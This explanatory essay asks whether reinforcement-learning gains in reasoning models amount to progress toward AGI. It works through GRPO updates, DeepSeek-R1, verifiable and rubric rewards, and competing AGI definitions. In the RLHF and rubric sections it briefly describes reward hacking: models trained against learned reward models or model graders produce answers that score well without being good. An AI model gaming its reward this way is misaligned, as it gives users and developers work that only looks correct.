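# Do reasoning gains from reinforcement learning bring language models closer to artificial general intelligence?

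## How reinforcement learning trains a language model to reason

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Developers make such models mainly by reinforcement learning (RL), a kind of training in which a system tries actions and a program adjusts it to make the rewarded ones more likely. Since late 2024, reasoning models' results in mathematics, programming and puzzles have improved steeply. Researchers disagree about whether this is progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with abilities as broad as a human's, partly because they set different thresholds for AGI and partly because they disagree about what the training does to a model. The answer to that second question depends largely on the details of the training procedure, which is fairly simple.

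### From predicting text to working through a problem

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a program runs the model over a very large body of text and repeatedly adjusts its parameters (the numbers inside it) so that it assigns a higher probability to the token that actually came next. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters. The company pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens from web pages and e-books, according to its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

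The model after this stage is called the base model, and it continues text. To generate an answer, software draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating these steps until the answer ends. Because the draws are random, the same question can get a right answer on one try and a wrong one on the next, and RL depends on that variation.

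A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it produces, so it does very little when it answers immediately. Writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, lets it do more. In his lecture *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, Nathan Lambert gives the example of summing all primes below 20. A reasoning model lists the primes and adds them one at a time (2 + 3 = 5, 5 + 5 = 10, 10 + 7 = 17) until it reaches 77. Each partial sum becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next token, so the model never has to do the whole calculation in a single prediction. Researchers knew by 2022 that a simple prompt such as "Let's think step by step" could elicit these steps. But prompting can only draw on behavior the model has already learned, whereas RL changes how likely the model is to produce each step.

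Longer chains use more inference compute, the computation it takes to run a model rather than train it. Another way to use inference compute is majority voting, which means sampling many answers and taking the most common one. In his lecture *RL for LLMs*, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown cites Minerva, an earlier language model for mathematics, whose score on a set of competition problems rose from 33.6% to 50.3% with majority voting. The benefit flattened out before 100 samples.

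### One update, step by step

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from an automatic check, such as comparing the output with a known answer or running a program's tests. Several algorithms can use these rewards to update the model. A popular one is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is a rule for choosing actions, which here is the model being trained.

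An update starts with a question from the training set, such as a contest problem with a known result. The training program samples a group of answers from the current model. This example uses 8 answers, though DeepSeek drew 16 per question for its R1 models. Each answer contains a chain of thought followed by a final result in an agreed place, such as a box, where a program can find it.

A checker compares each final answer with the reference answer and returns a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For a programming problem, it runs the code against test cases instead. The steps leading to the answer don't affect the reward. If 2 of the 8 answers are correct, the rewards are two 1s and six 0s.

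The program now works out how much better or worse each answer did than its group. This figure is the advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are, is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, about −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero.

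Finally, the program adjusts the parameters to make the tokens of the two correct answers more likely and those of the six wrong answers less likely. The size of the adjustment depends on the advantage. In GRPO's basic form, every token in an answer has the same advantage. A correct answer may contain a false step that didn't affect the result, and the update makes that step more likely too. The method relies on many attempts to correct this, since steps that help appear more often in correct answers than in wrong ones.

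Two devices keep a single update from changing the model too much. The first, clipping, applies to a ratio in GRPO's objective, which is the probability that the adjusted model gives a token divided by the probability that the old model gave it. The objective multiplies the advantage by this ratio. Once the ratio leaves a set range in the direction that the advantage favours, moving it further does not increase the objective. For example, a token in one of the correct answers contributes 1.73 at the start, when the ratio is 1. If the upper limit is 1.2, it can contribute at most 1.2 × 1.73, or 2.08. The second device is a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which trains models on mathematics first and then on other kinds of reasoning, omits this penalty to encourage exploration. According to Lambert, most RLVR on single-answer mathematics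 also omits it, though developers have begun to bring it back for long tasks, where training is less stable.

Because GRPO grades each answer against its own group, the size of the push depends on how rare success was.

| Correct answers out of 8 | Mean reward | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
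| 2 | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | none to score |

In the top row, all eight answers are wrong, so every reward equals the mean and reward minus mean is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so the formula would divide zero by zero; in practice the advantage counts as 0.) One attempt may have come within a line of the solution and another may have been nonsense, but the update treats them the same. A group with eight correct answers provides no training signal either. *Reasoning Curriculum* therefore restricts its objective to groups with at least one correct and one incorrect answer. Lambert reports that other teams test questions in advance and keep those the model gets right roughly 20 to 80% of the time.

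So the starting model has to succeed occasionally. If it solves a problem once in a hundred tries, all 16 attempts in a group will fail about 85% of the time (0.99 to the 16th power). This may explain why the approach took off when it did, since Lambert says multiple sources date the first base models good enough for it to around 2024. The need for occasional success also leads to a dispute over whether the training adds abilities or makes a model reliable at what it could already do occasionally.

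### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI announced the first widely known reasoning model, o1, on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported its results on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students with 15 problems, each with a numerical answer. With one attempt per problem, o1 averaged 74% on the 2024 contest. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o averaged 12%, or 9.3% according to a table later in the announcement. o1's accuracy rose with more RL and with more inference compute. OpenAI did not describe the algorithm, and it chose to show users a summary of the chain of thought instead of the original.

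In January 2025, DeepSeek published R1 and gave outsiders a full account of how it was trained. A peer-reviewed version followed in *Nature* that September. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* identifies the main innovation as rewarding the model for correct answers rather than having it follow reasoning examples selected by people.

The clearest case is R1-Zero, an experimental model that DeepSeek trained alongside R1. Developers usually follow pretraining with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. DeepSeek skipped that stage. During RL, it gave R1-Zero questions, told it to reason before answering, and rewarded correct answers in the right format. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 answers each, for a total of about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from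 15.6% to 77.9% with one answer per problem. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%.

R1-Zero's chains of thought also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and the model began to check its results, go back over earlier steps and try alternatives. At one point in training, the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent. No reward specifically targeted these behaviors, but training reinforced them because longer, self-correcting answers were more often correct.

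Only the RL stage lacked worked examples. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the pretraining text included a great deal of mathematics and code, and that some of the web pages contained answers generated by OpenAI's models. The base model had therefore been trained on plenty of reasoning before RL began. DeepSeek believes that pretrained models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning, and that hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computation bring it out.

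R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of thought and was weak at writing and general questions. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 with steps it had left out of R1-Zero: several thousand examples of readable reasoning at the start, a later round of supervised fine-tuning, and a second stage of RL with rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, almost the same as R1-Zero, but on a test of following precise instructions it scored 83.3%, up from 46.6% for R1-Zero.

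### Checked answers and human preferences

Chatbot developers had already used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for years. In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This method suits requests with no definitive answer, such as Lambert's example, "Explain opportunity cost in economics". A question such as "What is the sum of the primes below 20?" doesn't need a reward model, because a program can check whether the answer is 77.

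The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (November 2024), a published recipe for training open models. RLVR keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a verification function. Only the source of the reward differs, so both methods can use the same algorithm. *Tulu 3* used PPO, which is older than GRPO, while *DeepSeekMath* had already run GRPO with a learned reward model.

The source of the reward matters because a reward model only approximates what people want. A language model trained against it for long enough tends to produce answers that score well without being good, which researchers call reward hacking. For this reason, DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks. The second RL stage of R1 ran for 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 because it had found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking. A comparison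 with a known answer is much harder to exploit, so training can run longer.

*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) works only where a program, such as a compiler or an equation solver, can determine whether an answer is correct. This rules out creative writing and open-ended conversation. It also limits training in mathematics. For R1, DeepSeek collected 26,000 mathematical questions with a number, expression or equation as the answer and excluded proofs, because it is difficult to determine whether a proof is correct.

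### Tools, long tasks and rubrics

The first version of R1 could not use a search engine or a calculator, and DeepSeek had done little RL on software engineering because each check took so long. Developers spent much of the next eighteen months working on these gaps. In the resulting approach, called agentic RL, the model writes something, calls a tool, reads the result and continues, perhaps for hundreds of rounds. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) surveys applications that include web search, operating a computer through its screen, and programming. The arithmetic need not change. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), on mathematics with tools, computes the advantage as in the example above, except that each reward applies to an entire attempt, including its tool calls.

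Training a model to act takes more building work than training it to answer questions. A list of questions and answers is no longer enough, because the model's actions need to have effects. The model instead trains in an environment, which is software that responds to its actions and records the outcome. An easier option is to have another language model simulate the environment, but *ToolVerse* (2026) warns that such simulations invent facts, contradict themselves and lose track of what has already happened. Its method turns descriptions of tools into working software, maps which tools' outputs can serve as inputs to others, and uses that map to chain tools into long tasks.

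Long tasks also make it more common for every attempt in a group to fail, since one mistake near the end reduces an attempt's reward to zero. *Tev* (2026) addresses this with environments that reward progress as well as success. Suppose 8 attempts at a task all fail, but 4 of them get halfway and earn 0.5. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.25, so the better attempts have an advantage of +1 and the others −1. With pass-or-fail rewards, all 8 would have an advantage of zero. Coding agents helped write the programs that generate these environments, but once a program is written, no language model takes part in creating tasks, checking them or awarding rewards.

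For work that no program can check, developers have turned to rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria. For the question about opportunity cost, a rubric might give 0.5 for a correct definition, 0.3 for a fitting example and 0.2 for staying within a word limit; an answer that meets the first two earns 0.8. Usually a language model does the marking. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that RLVR is a special case in which the rubric's only criterion is a match with the known answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes a study in which combining checkable rewards for closed problems with rubric rewards for open questions worked better than using either alone. It also describes rubrics that mark down spurious steps in mathematical solutions, which a check of only the final answer would miss. When a model does the marking, training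 can exploit its mistakes, as in RLHF. Splitting the judgement into small, specific criteria makes mistakes less likely, but training can still exploit those that remain.

By 2026 developers were mixing all of these rewards, and Lambert writes that the clean distinction between RLHF and RLVR is useful for teaching but rarely holds in practice. Models also run for longer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the scaling of inference compute as widespread among developers. According to Brown, o1 worked for seconds and its successor o3 for minutes, while the systems of 2026, with supporting software around the model, work for days or weeks.

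### The question that the gains raise

None of this shows how far improvement on trained tasks extends to other tasks. In one small example, the stage of DeepSeek-R1's training that concentrated on reasoning raised accuracy on the AIME from 59.0% to 74.0%, but on two tests of open-ended replies, one score rose from 50.1 to 55.8 and the other fell from 77.0 to 73.2. OpenAI's o1 had earlier shown similarly uneven results. ARC Prize, which runs a benchmark of abstract puzzles called ARC-AGI, tested the model after its release, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 results* contrasted its impressive AIME scores with its modest scores on the puzzles.

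Models have improved a great deal since then, and their training now covers a wider range of tasks. This makes the results harder to interpret, because a high score on a new kind of task may come from broader ability or from training on similar tasks. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) accepts that RLVR is effective where answers can be checked, but argues that gains in "reasoning" should be treated as provisional until evaluations control for factors such as the number of attempts each model gets. It also remains unclear what large gains on problems that training can reward show about a model's general ability.

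## What is meant by artificial general intelligence

What a gain on checkable problems shows about artificial general intelligence depends on what an author means by the term. Mark Gubrud used it in a 1997 paper on military technologies for systems that rival the human brain and can stand in for human intelligence in nearly any operation. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper, and it became the title of a book by Ben Goertzel. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), that book described systems that could "learn to solve new problems" unknown at the time of their creation. Later definitions still differ in whether they emphasize doing human work or learning, and in which people they compare the machine with.

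### Economic output

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition doesn't depend on how a system gets its results or whether it learns anything while producing them.

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI*, find OpenAI's definition, which is based on economically valuable work, usable as a measure but criticize it in two ways. Some abilities associated with intelligence, such as emotional intelligence, have no clear economic value. Also, a system produces economic value only once somebody deploys it, so a machine able to do the work might not count as AGI if a law or a safety concern kept it out of use. They add that valuable work includes physical work, though OpenAI probably didn't mean to include it, since it closed its robotics division in 2021. Hendrycks,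 Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, object to using money as a measure at all, because the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent.

Under the Charter, a gain in multi-step reasoning on contest problems is indirect evidence of progress toward artificial general intelligence, because firms don't pay for the answers. Better programming is more direct evidence because firms do pay for programs, but programming is one kind of work and the Charter requires most kinds.

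### Breadth and depth of performance

Morris and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, reviewed nine earlier definitions of artificial general intelligence and proposed a scale with two dimensions. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and it has five levels above a level 0 for things that are not AI. Generality is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a given level, and is classed as either narrow or general.

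| Level | Required performance | Narrow system at this level | Earlier definition of AGI that fits here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | At least that of an unskilled human | SHRDLU, a rule-based program of 1971 | Agüera y Arcas and Norvig: language models of 2023 already are AGI |
| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | Legg: the cognitive tasks that people can typically do |
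| 3. Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly | – |
| 4. Exceptional | 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue | OpenAI's Charter |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | – |

From level 2 upward, the percentiles refer to people who have the relevant skill, so a system's English essays are compared only with those of adults who are literate and fluent in English. To count as general, a system must reach the level on most non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning a new skill or recognizing when to ask for help. Morris and colleagues do not specify how many tasks are enough, but they expect it to be a very high share, though not all, since people don't do everything well either. A system that passes the tests qualifies even if no one deploys it.

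Shane Legg has used the term "minimal AGI" for an agent that can do the cognitive things typical people can do, which is well below what the most gifted people achieve. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, sets a higher standard. He wants a system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have, including the inventiveness of great scientists. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, rejects the term because he thinks human intelligence is specialized, so a machine that matched it would be human-level without being general. His objection mostly doesn't undermine definitions based on human abilities, because their tests could stay the same without the word "general".

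A gain in reasoning counts as progress on the Levels scale if it improves performance on more tasks. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues rated the leading language models "Emerging". They judged the models competent at short essays and simple code but not at most tasks, and gave mathematics and factual accuracy as examples of weakness. RL has since corrected much of the weakness in mathematics. But a model that goes from good to superb at mathematics improves in only one area, and its general rating depends on its performance in the others.

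The scale also has only two values for generality, so it cannot record partial breadth. A model that masters law and medicine on top of mathematics and code keeps the same rating until it passes the unspecified mark for "most tasks". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticized the scale for this in 2025 and proposed five levels of generality instead, according to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026).

### A profile of cognitive abilities

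Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as a machine that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To measure this, they use Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a hierarchy of mental abilities that psychologists derived from statistical analysis of many test batteries. They score a machine on ten broad abilities, each worth up to 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

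| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From spelling to long documents | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Novel problems that habit can't solve | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
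| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluent recall without invention | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Mathematics and on-the-spot reasoning account for 13 of the 30 points that separate the two models. Better reasoning therefore counts as progress under this definition, but only up to a limit that GPT-5 has nearly reached. GPT-5 already has full marks in mathematics and lacks only 3 points in on-the-spot reasoning, for inducing hidden rules and adapting to feedback. The mathematics tests stop at what a well-educated adult might know, so a model could advance from contest problems to open research questions without raising its mathematics score.

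Better reasoning may help elsewhere, for example with visual puzzles. It can also lower scores on speed tests. Hendrycks and colleagues note that GPT-5 often takes a long time in its "thinking" mode, and several of these tests take only seconds.

The largest gap is in long-term storage, where the score is zero. The tests include recalling the name of someone the system met yesterday and applying a formatting standard from earlier in the week. Developers work around the gap by giving the model very long texts or letting it search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" because they use strengths in some areas to hide weaknesses in others. They also caution against relying on their total score. A system with 90 points but no long-term storage would have a kind of amnesia, and others could reasonably choose not to weight the ten abilities equally.

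Burnell and colleagues, including Legg and Morris, propose assessing ten faculties separately, without combining the results into a total score: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. Testers would give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to the system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. They would then plot the share of people that the system outperforms on each faculty. A system above the median on all ten would match at least half the sample on each faculty. Reaching the 99th percentile on all ten would be far harder.

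Under this framework, a gain in reasoning directly improves one faculty and probably improves problem solving too. The other faculties can stay the same, and a serious weakness in any of them would probably leave the system unable to do some things that most people can. Burnell and colleagues find that existing tests have the biggest gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. A program can't easily check answers in these areas, so the framework is hardest to apply to the faculties that RL is least certain to improve.

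They would test the whole system rather than the bare model, including its harness, the software that supplies the model with prompts, tools and memory. They acknowledge that this is awkward, because the same model then counts as more intelligent in a better harness, much as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

### Efficiency at learning

None of these definitions takes account of how much training a system needed to reach its level. For Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, that is the central question. Skill depends heavily on prior knowledge and practice, so a developer with unlimited data can "buy" as much skill at a task as desired, and the skill then reveals little about what the system would do with a task its makers didn't foresee. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out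 several refinements, his measure has this form:

intelligence = average over a range of tasks of [generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

Generalization difficulty is how far a task departs from what the system has practiced. Priors are what the system knows at the outset, and experience is what it takes in while learning. Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a new game, and both have a generalization difficulty of 1 and priors of 1, in arbitrary units. If one needs 1 unit of experience and the other needs 99, their intelligence scores for that game are 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2 and 1/(1 + 99) = 1/100, even though they would do equally well on a test of skill.

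On this measure, a gain in reasoning may hardly count. R1-Zero's steep rise on the AIME took millions of practice answers, and all of that experience goes in the denominator. A gain would count if the trained model could learn an unfamiliar kind of task from fewer examples than before. RL may have this effect, but a mathematics score can't establish it.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but questions whether it is all that people ordinarily mean by the word. A very knowledgeable system that learned slowly could still do most of the world's office work, and it would then fit the Charter's definition well.

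### Criteria that forecasters use

Forecasters need a definition that somebody can eventually mark as met or not met, so theirs are lists of tests. The forecasting site Metaculus has two much-cited questions. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* defines AGI as a single unified system that can:

- reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges converse by text and try to tell machine from human;
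- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, where common sense determines what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten such exams in its training data;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms in the equivalent of under 100 hours of play.

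The system must also be able to explain its reasoning on a question or report its progress in the game, which rules out a bundle of separate programs. Reasoning gains count by definition toward the SAT criterion and are indirect evidence of progress on the Winograd sentences. They help little with learning a video game from its screen. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) calls the Turing test the hardest of the four because it is the only one in which someone is trying to make the machine fail.

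Metaculus's other question, about the first "general AI system", is much stricter. The system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio, and use a robot to assemble a complex model car from instructions. It must also score at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average on a broad set of exam questions, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt. Better reasoning helps directly with the exams and programming problems, but hardly at all with the model car. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction market that copies the question, lists three ways to settle it: a demonstration, a credible statement by the developers that their system meets all the criteria (including the model car), or a vote by the question's author and two AI experts.

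In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and practiced forecasters, used a demanding definition: AI that is better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. This definition is similar to the Charter's but replaces "most" with "every". Reasoning gains are again indirect evidence of progress toward it.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, uses several milestones instead of a single threshold. They include an AI that could replace an AI company's entire coding staff, one that outperforms the best human AI researchers, and one that at least matches top experts at virtually all cognitive work. The coding milestone is the closest to what RL trains. But a higher score on programming tests is only evidence of progress toward it, because a coding staff also has to decide what is worth building and keep large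 systems running for years.

### GPT-6 Astra under four definitions

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its president suggested that people might one day say AGI was created around the time of this model. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* presents OpenAI's results alongside those of outside testers, and the same results support different conclusions about whether AGI has been reached.

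Under the Charter, Astra has not been shown to qualify.

Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether agents can complete business workflows across several applications. Without a human score for comparison, this result can't prove that Astra is worse than an office worker. But it also doesn't support the claim that Astra outperforms humans at most valuable work, which is what the Charter requires.

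The case is better on the Levels scale, where Astra would have to match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks to count as a "Competent AGI". It far exceeds that level in mathematics, where OpenAI reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level problems. Factual accuracy, the other weakness that Morris and colleagues named in 2023, is harder to judge, because OpenAI measured a hallucination rate of 4.2% and the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured 51%. One can reasonably argue that Astra is a "Competent AGI" but can't prove it, because nobody has agreed on the list of tasks.

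Under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, the answer is more firmly no, at least for now. Full marks in mathematics and on-the-spot reasoning would raise GPT-5's score only from 57 to 60. Astra may well have improved on other abilities, but it can't score above 90 without long-term memory storage, and none of the results above show whether it remembers what a user told it days earlier.

Chollet's measure sets no threshold for general intelligence, so it can only show degrees of progress. Astra did very well on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like puzzles, where it needed fewer actions than people did, although its score depended a good deal on the harness. However, counting actions leaves out the model's earlier training, which Chollet's formula would include. ARC Prize called the result meaningful progress but declined to call Astra AGI.

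Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, ran a similar exercise on evidence from 2024 and 2025. He tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed under a definition based purely on task performance but failed under a scale of capability levels, a psychometric profile and a measure of skill acquisition. It could not be judged under the economic definition without evidence that AI was replacing workers. He chose the definitions and did the scoring alone, so the exercise is more an illustration of the problem than a measurement.

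### Have critics moved the threshold?

People who see AGI as close often make an old complaint, that critics set a harder test whenever a machine passes the last one. Chollet quotes the writer Pamela McCorduck, who observed that each time somebody got a computer to do something new, such as playing good checkers, critics said it wasn't thinking. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise call AGI "a constantly moving goalpost".

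There is some evidence that the standard for artificial general intelligence has risen. The Turing test was for decades the best-known threshold for machine intelligence. Morris and colleagues now consider it insufficient because language models pass some versions of it, and IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* calls it "defunct". Metaculus also renamed its easier AGI question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, so a system that meets the question's four criteria, which the old title would have called an AGI, is now only "weakly general". However, the original text already said that the question set "an arguably somewhat lower bar" than a separate question about human-machine parity.

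Chollet replies that the earlier thresholds were poor proxies. A person who plays chess well must have learned it, and someone who can learn chess can usually learn many other things, so skill at chess is good evidence of general ability in people. A chess program may have reached the same skill because researchers designed it for chess, in which case its skill reflects their intelligence, not the program's. The inference from skill to general ability therefore fails for machines, as it already did in 1960.

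A developer could make a modern model meet most of Metaculus's criteria for artificial general intelligence by training it on the specific tasks they include. *None of these indicators actually imply that the "AGI" meeting them would be dangerous or catastrophic to humanity*, an argument posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a hypothetical developer who fine-tunes GPT-5 on SAT questions, Winograd sentences and *Montezuma's Revenge*. The result would be one system, with one set of parameters, that could talk about all three but might be worse than before at everything else.

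The reply is credible only if critics commit to a standard in advance, since anyone can call a test a poor proxy after a machine has passed it. Some critics did so. Chollet published his definition in 2019, five years before the first widely known reasoning model. In 2022 Gary Marcus, a prominent skeptic of language models, named five tasks: understand a film, understand a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write a bug-free program of 10,000 lines, and convert mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbolic form. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) reports that his threshold was a single system succeeding in at least three. The last two tasks are close to what RL with automatic checks trains, so Marcus took a real risk of being proved wrong. ARC Prize also stated, when it launched ARC-AGI-3, that a perfect score would not be proof of AGI.

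Morris and colleagues argue that a system could pass Marcus's tasks without being an AGI, although failing them may show that it is not one. If so, passing a list of tasks can never settle whether a system is an AGI, and some suspicion that the thresholds are being moved will remain. They propose a benchmark to which testers keep adding new tasks, but a developer could easily see this as moving the threshold again.

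Developers have also changed their definitions. OpenAI's Charter describes AGI in terms of outperforming humans at valuable work, while OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans" and doesn't mention work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as "a moment in time", according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*. By April 2026 he had published new principles, which give AGI less prominence according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) notes that Morris and colleagues also leave room to revise their definition if researchers learn to measure the processes inside a model.

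People who revise the definition of AGI may have something to gain, though revising a definition is often sensible. Aguilera Briones points out that whoever defines AGI also determines when someone can announce its arrival, and that such an announcement can move company valuations and trigger or delay regulation. He doubts that better models will end the argument, because the definitions measure different things. It is fair to accuse critics or developers of moving the threshold if they accepted a test and then dropped it once they knew the result. The accusation doesn't apply to Chollet, who rejected skill at particular tasks as a test before the reasoning models existed.

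## The view that reinforcement learning is a direct route to general intelligence

Some researchers believe that the method behind today's reasoning models will lead to AGI if developers keep extending it. They don't think anybody has to invent a new kind of learning first. Their case comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Pretraining gives a model broad knowledge, including knowledge of how people work through problems.
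2. RL turns that knowledge into goal-directed problem solving, in which the model takes steps because they tend to lead to a result.
3. The same method works in any domain where a person or a program can judge success.
4. Training in a wider range of environments produces wider transfer, which means improvement on tasks of a kind that the training did not contain.
5. Therefore more of the same (more environments, more training, more computation) leads to AGI.

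Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, comes closest to endorsing the whole argument, while others have argued for particular steps. He has a demanding form of AGI in mind, and told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that he expects a "country of geniuses in a data center". Anthropic describes such systems as at least matching Nobel Prize winners intellectually, able to use the interfaces available to a person working digitally, and able to interact with the physical world. A system could count as a "Competent AGI" on the Levels scale long before it met this standard.

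### Language as a starting point

RL produced superhuman players of Go and chess years before it produced good reasoning in language models, but it didn't produce anything general. In his April 2025 essay *The Second Half*, Shunyu Yao, then at OpenAI, claims that "RL finally generalizes." He writes that a single recipe now handles software engineering, creative writing, olympiad-level mathematics, operating a computer by mouse and keyboard, and long-form question answering. A year earlier, he says, most AI researchers would have laughed at the idea.

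Yao credits the change to what the model knows before RL begins. Without that knowledge, letting an agent reason should make learning harder, because a thought earns no reward by itself and there are endless thoughts to choose from. Yao compares thoughts to empty boxes. If one of two boxes holds $1 million, a random choice earns $500,000 on average, but adding 98 empty boxes lowers the average to $10,000. Someone who has met such boxes in many earlier games, however, may have learned that opening certain empty ones helps to find the money. Pretraining gives a language model this kind of experience. For example, checking a sum by a second method earns no reward directly, but a model that has read thousands of worked solutions is already reasonably likely to try such a check, and RL can then reinforce it.

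This explanation connects the first two premises, and it fits what DeepSeek found with R1-Zero, whose base model was trained on a great deal of mathematics. It also fits the claim in the interview notes in Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* that reasoning models could only have appeared after GPT-4.

Yao's list of tasks is weaker support for the fourth premise. It shows that one method can succeed at many kinds of task when developers apply it to each, but not that training on some of those tasks improves performance on the others. The word "generalizes" can mean either. Yao himself expects the hard part of AI research to shift from solving problems to defining them and working out how to evaluate the results. If he is right, people will still have to decide what each new piece of training should reward.

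### Thinking for longer

Noam Brown's argument about computation began with poker. Research labs used to enter their poker programs in an annual competition, which Brown remembers turning into a contest to scale up models. In 2015, he and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University challenged four top professionals to 80,000 hands, with $120,000 in prize money. The university's program, Claudico, lost by 9.1 big blinds (forced bets that set the scale of the stakes) per 100 hands.

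A second poker match followed in 2017, and Imbue (2023), an AI company that interviewed Brown, credits him with the first AI to defeat top humans at no-limit Texas hold'em. Brown learned from poker that planning is important, meaning that a program should use computation during play to work out where its options lead. He sees the same pattern in Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero was superhuman when it searched through possible moves before playing, but its network was much weaker without the search.

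In that February 2023 interview, nineteen months before OpenAI announced o1, Brown observed that developers of language models were scaling up training while the cost of inference stayed fixed. A query to a model without reasoning cost less than a cent, so a user willing to spend $1,000 on a hard problem could in principle apply over 100,000 times as much computation to it. But language models lacked a good way to use that much computation. Search in poker and Go depended on the rules of each game, whereas a chain of thought can be about anything, and RL trains the model to make the extra tokens useful.

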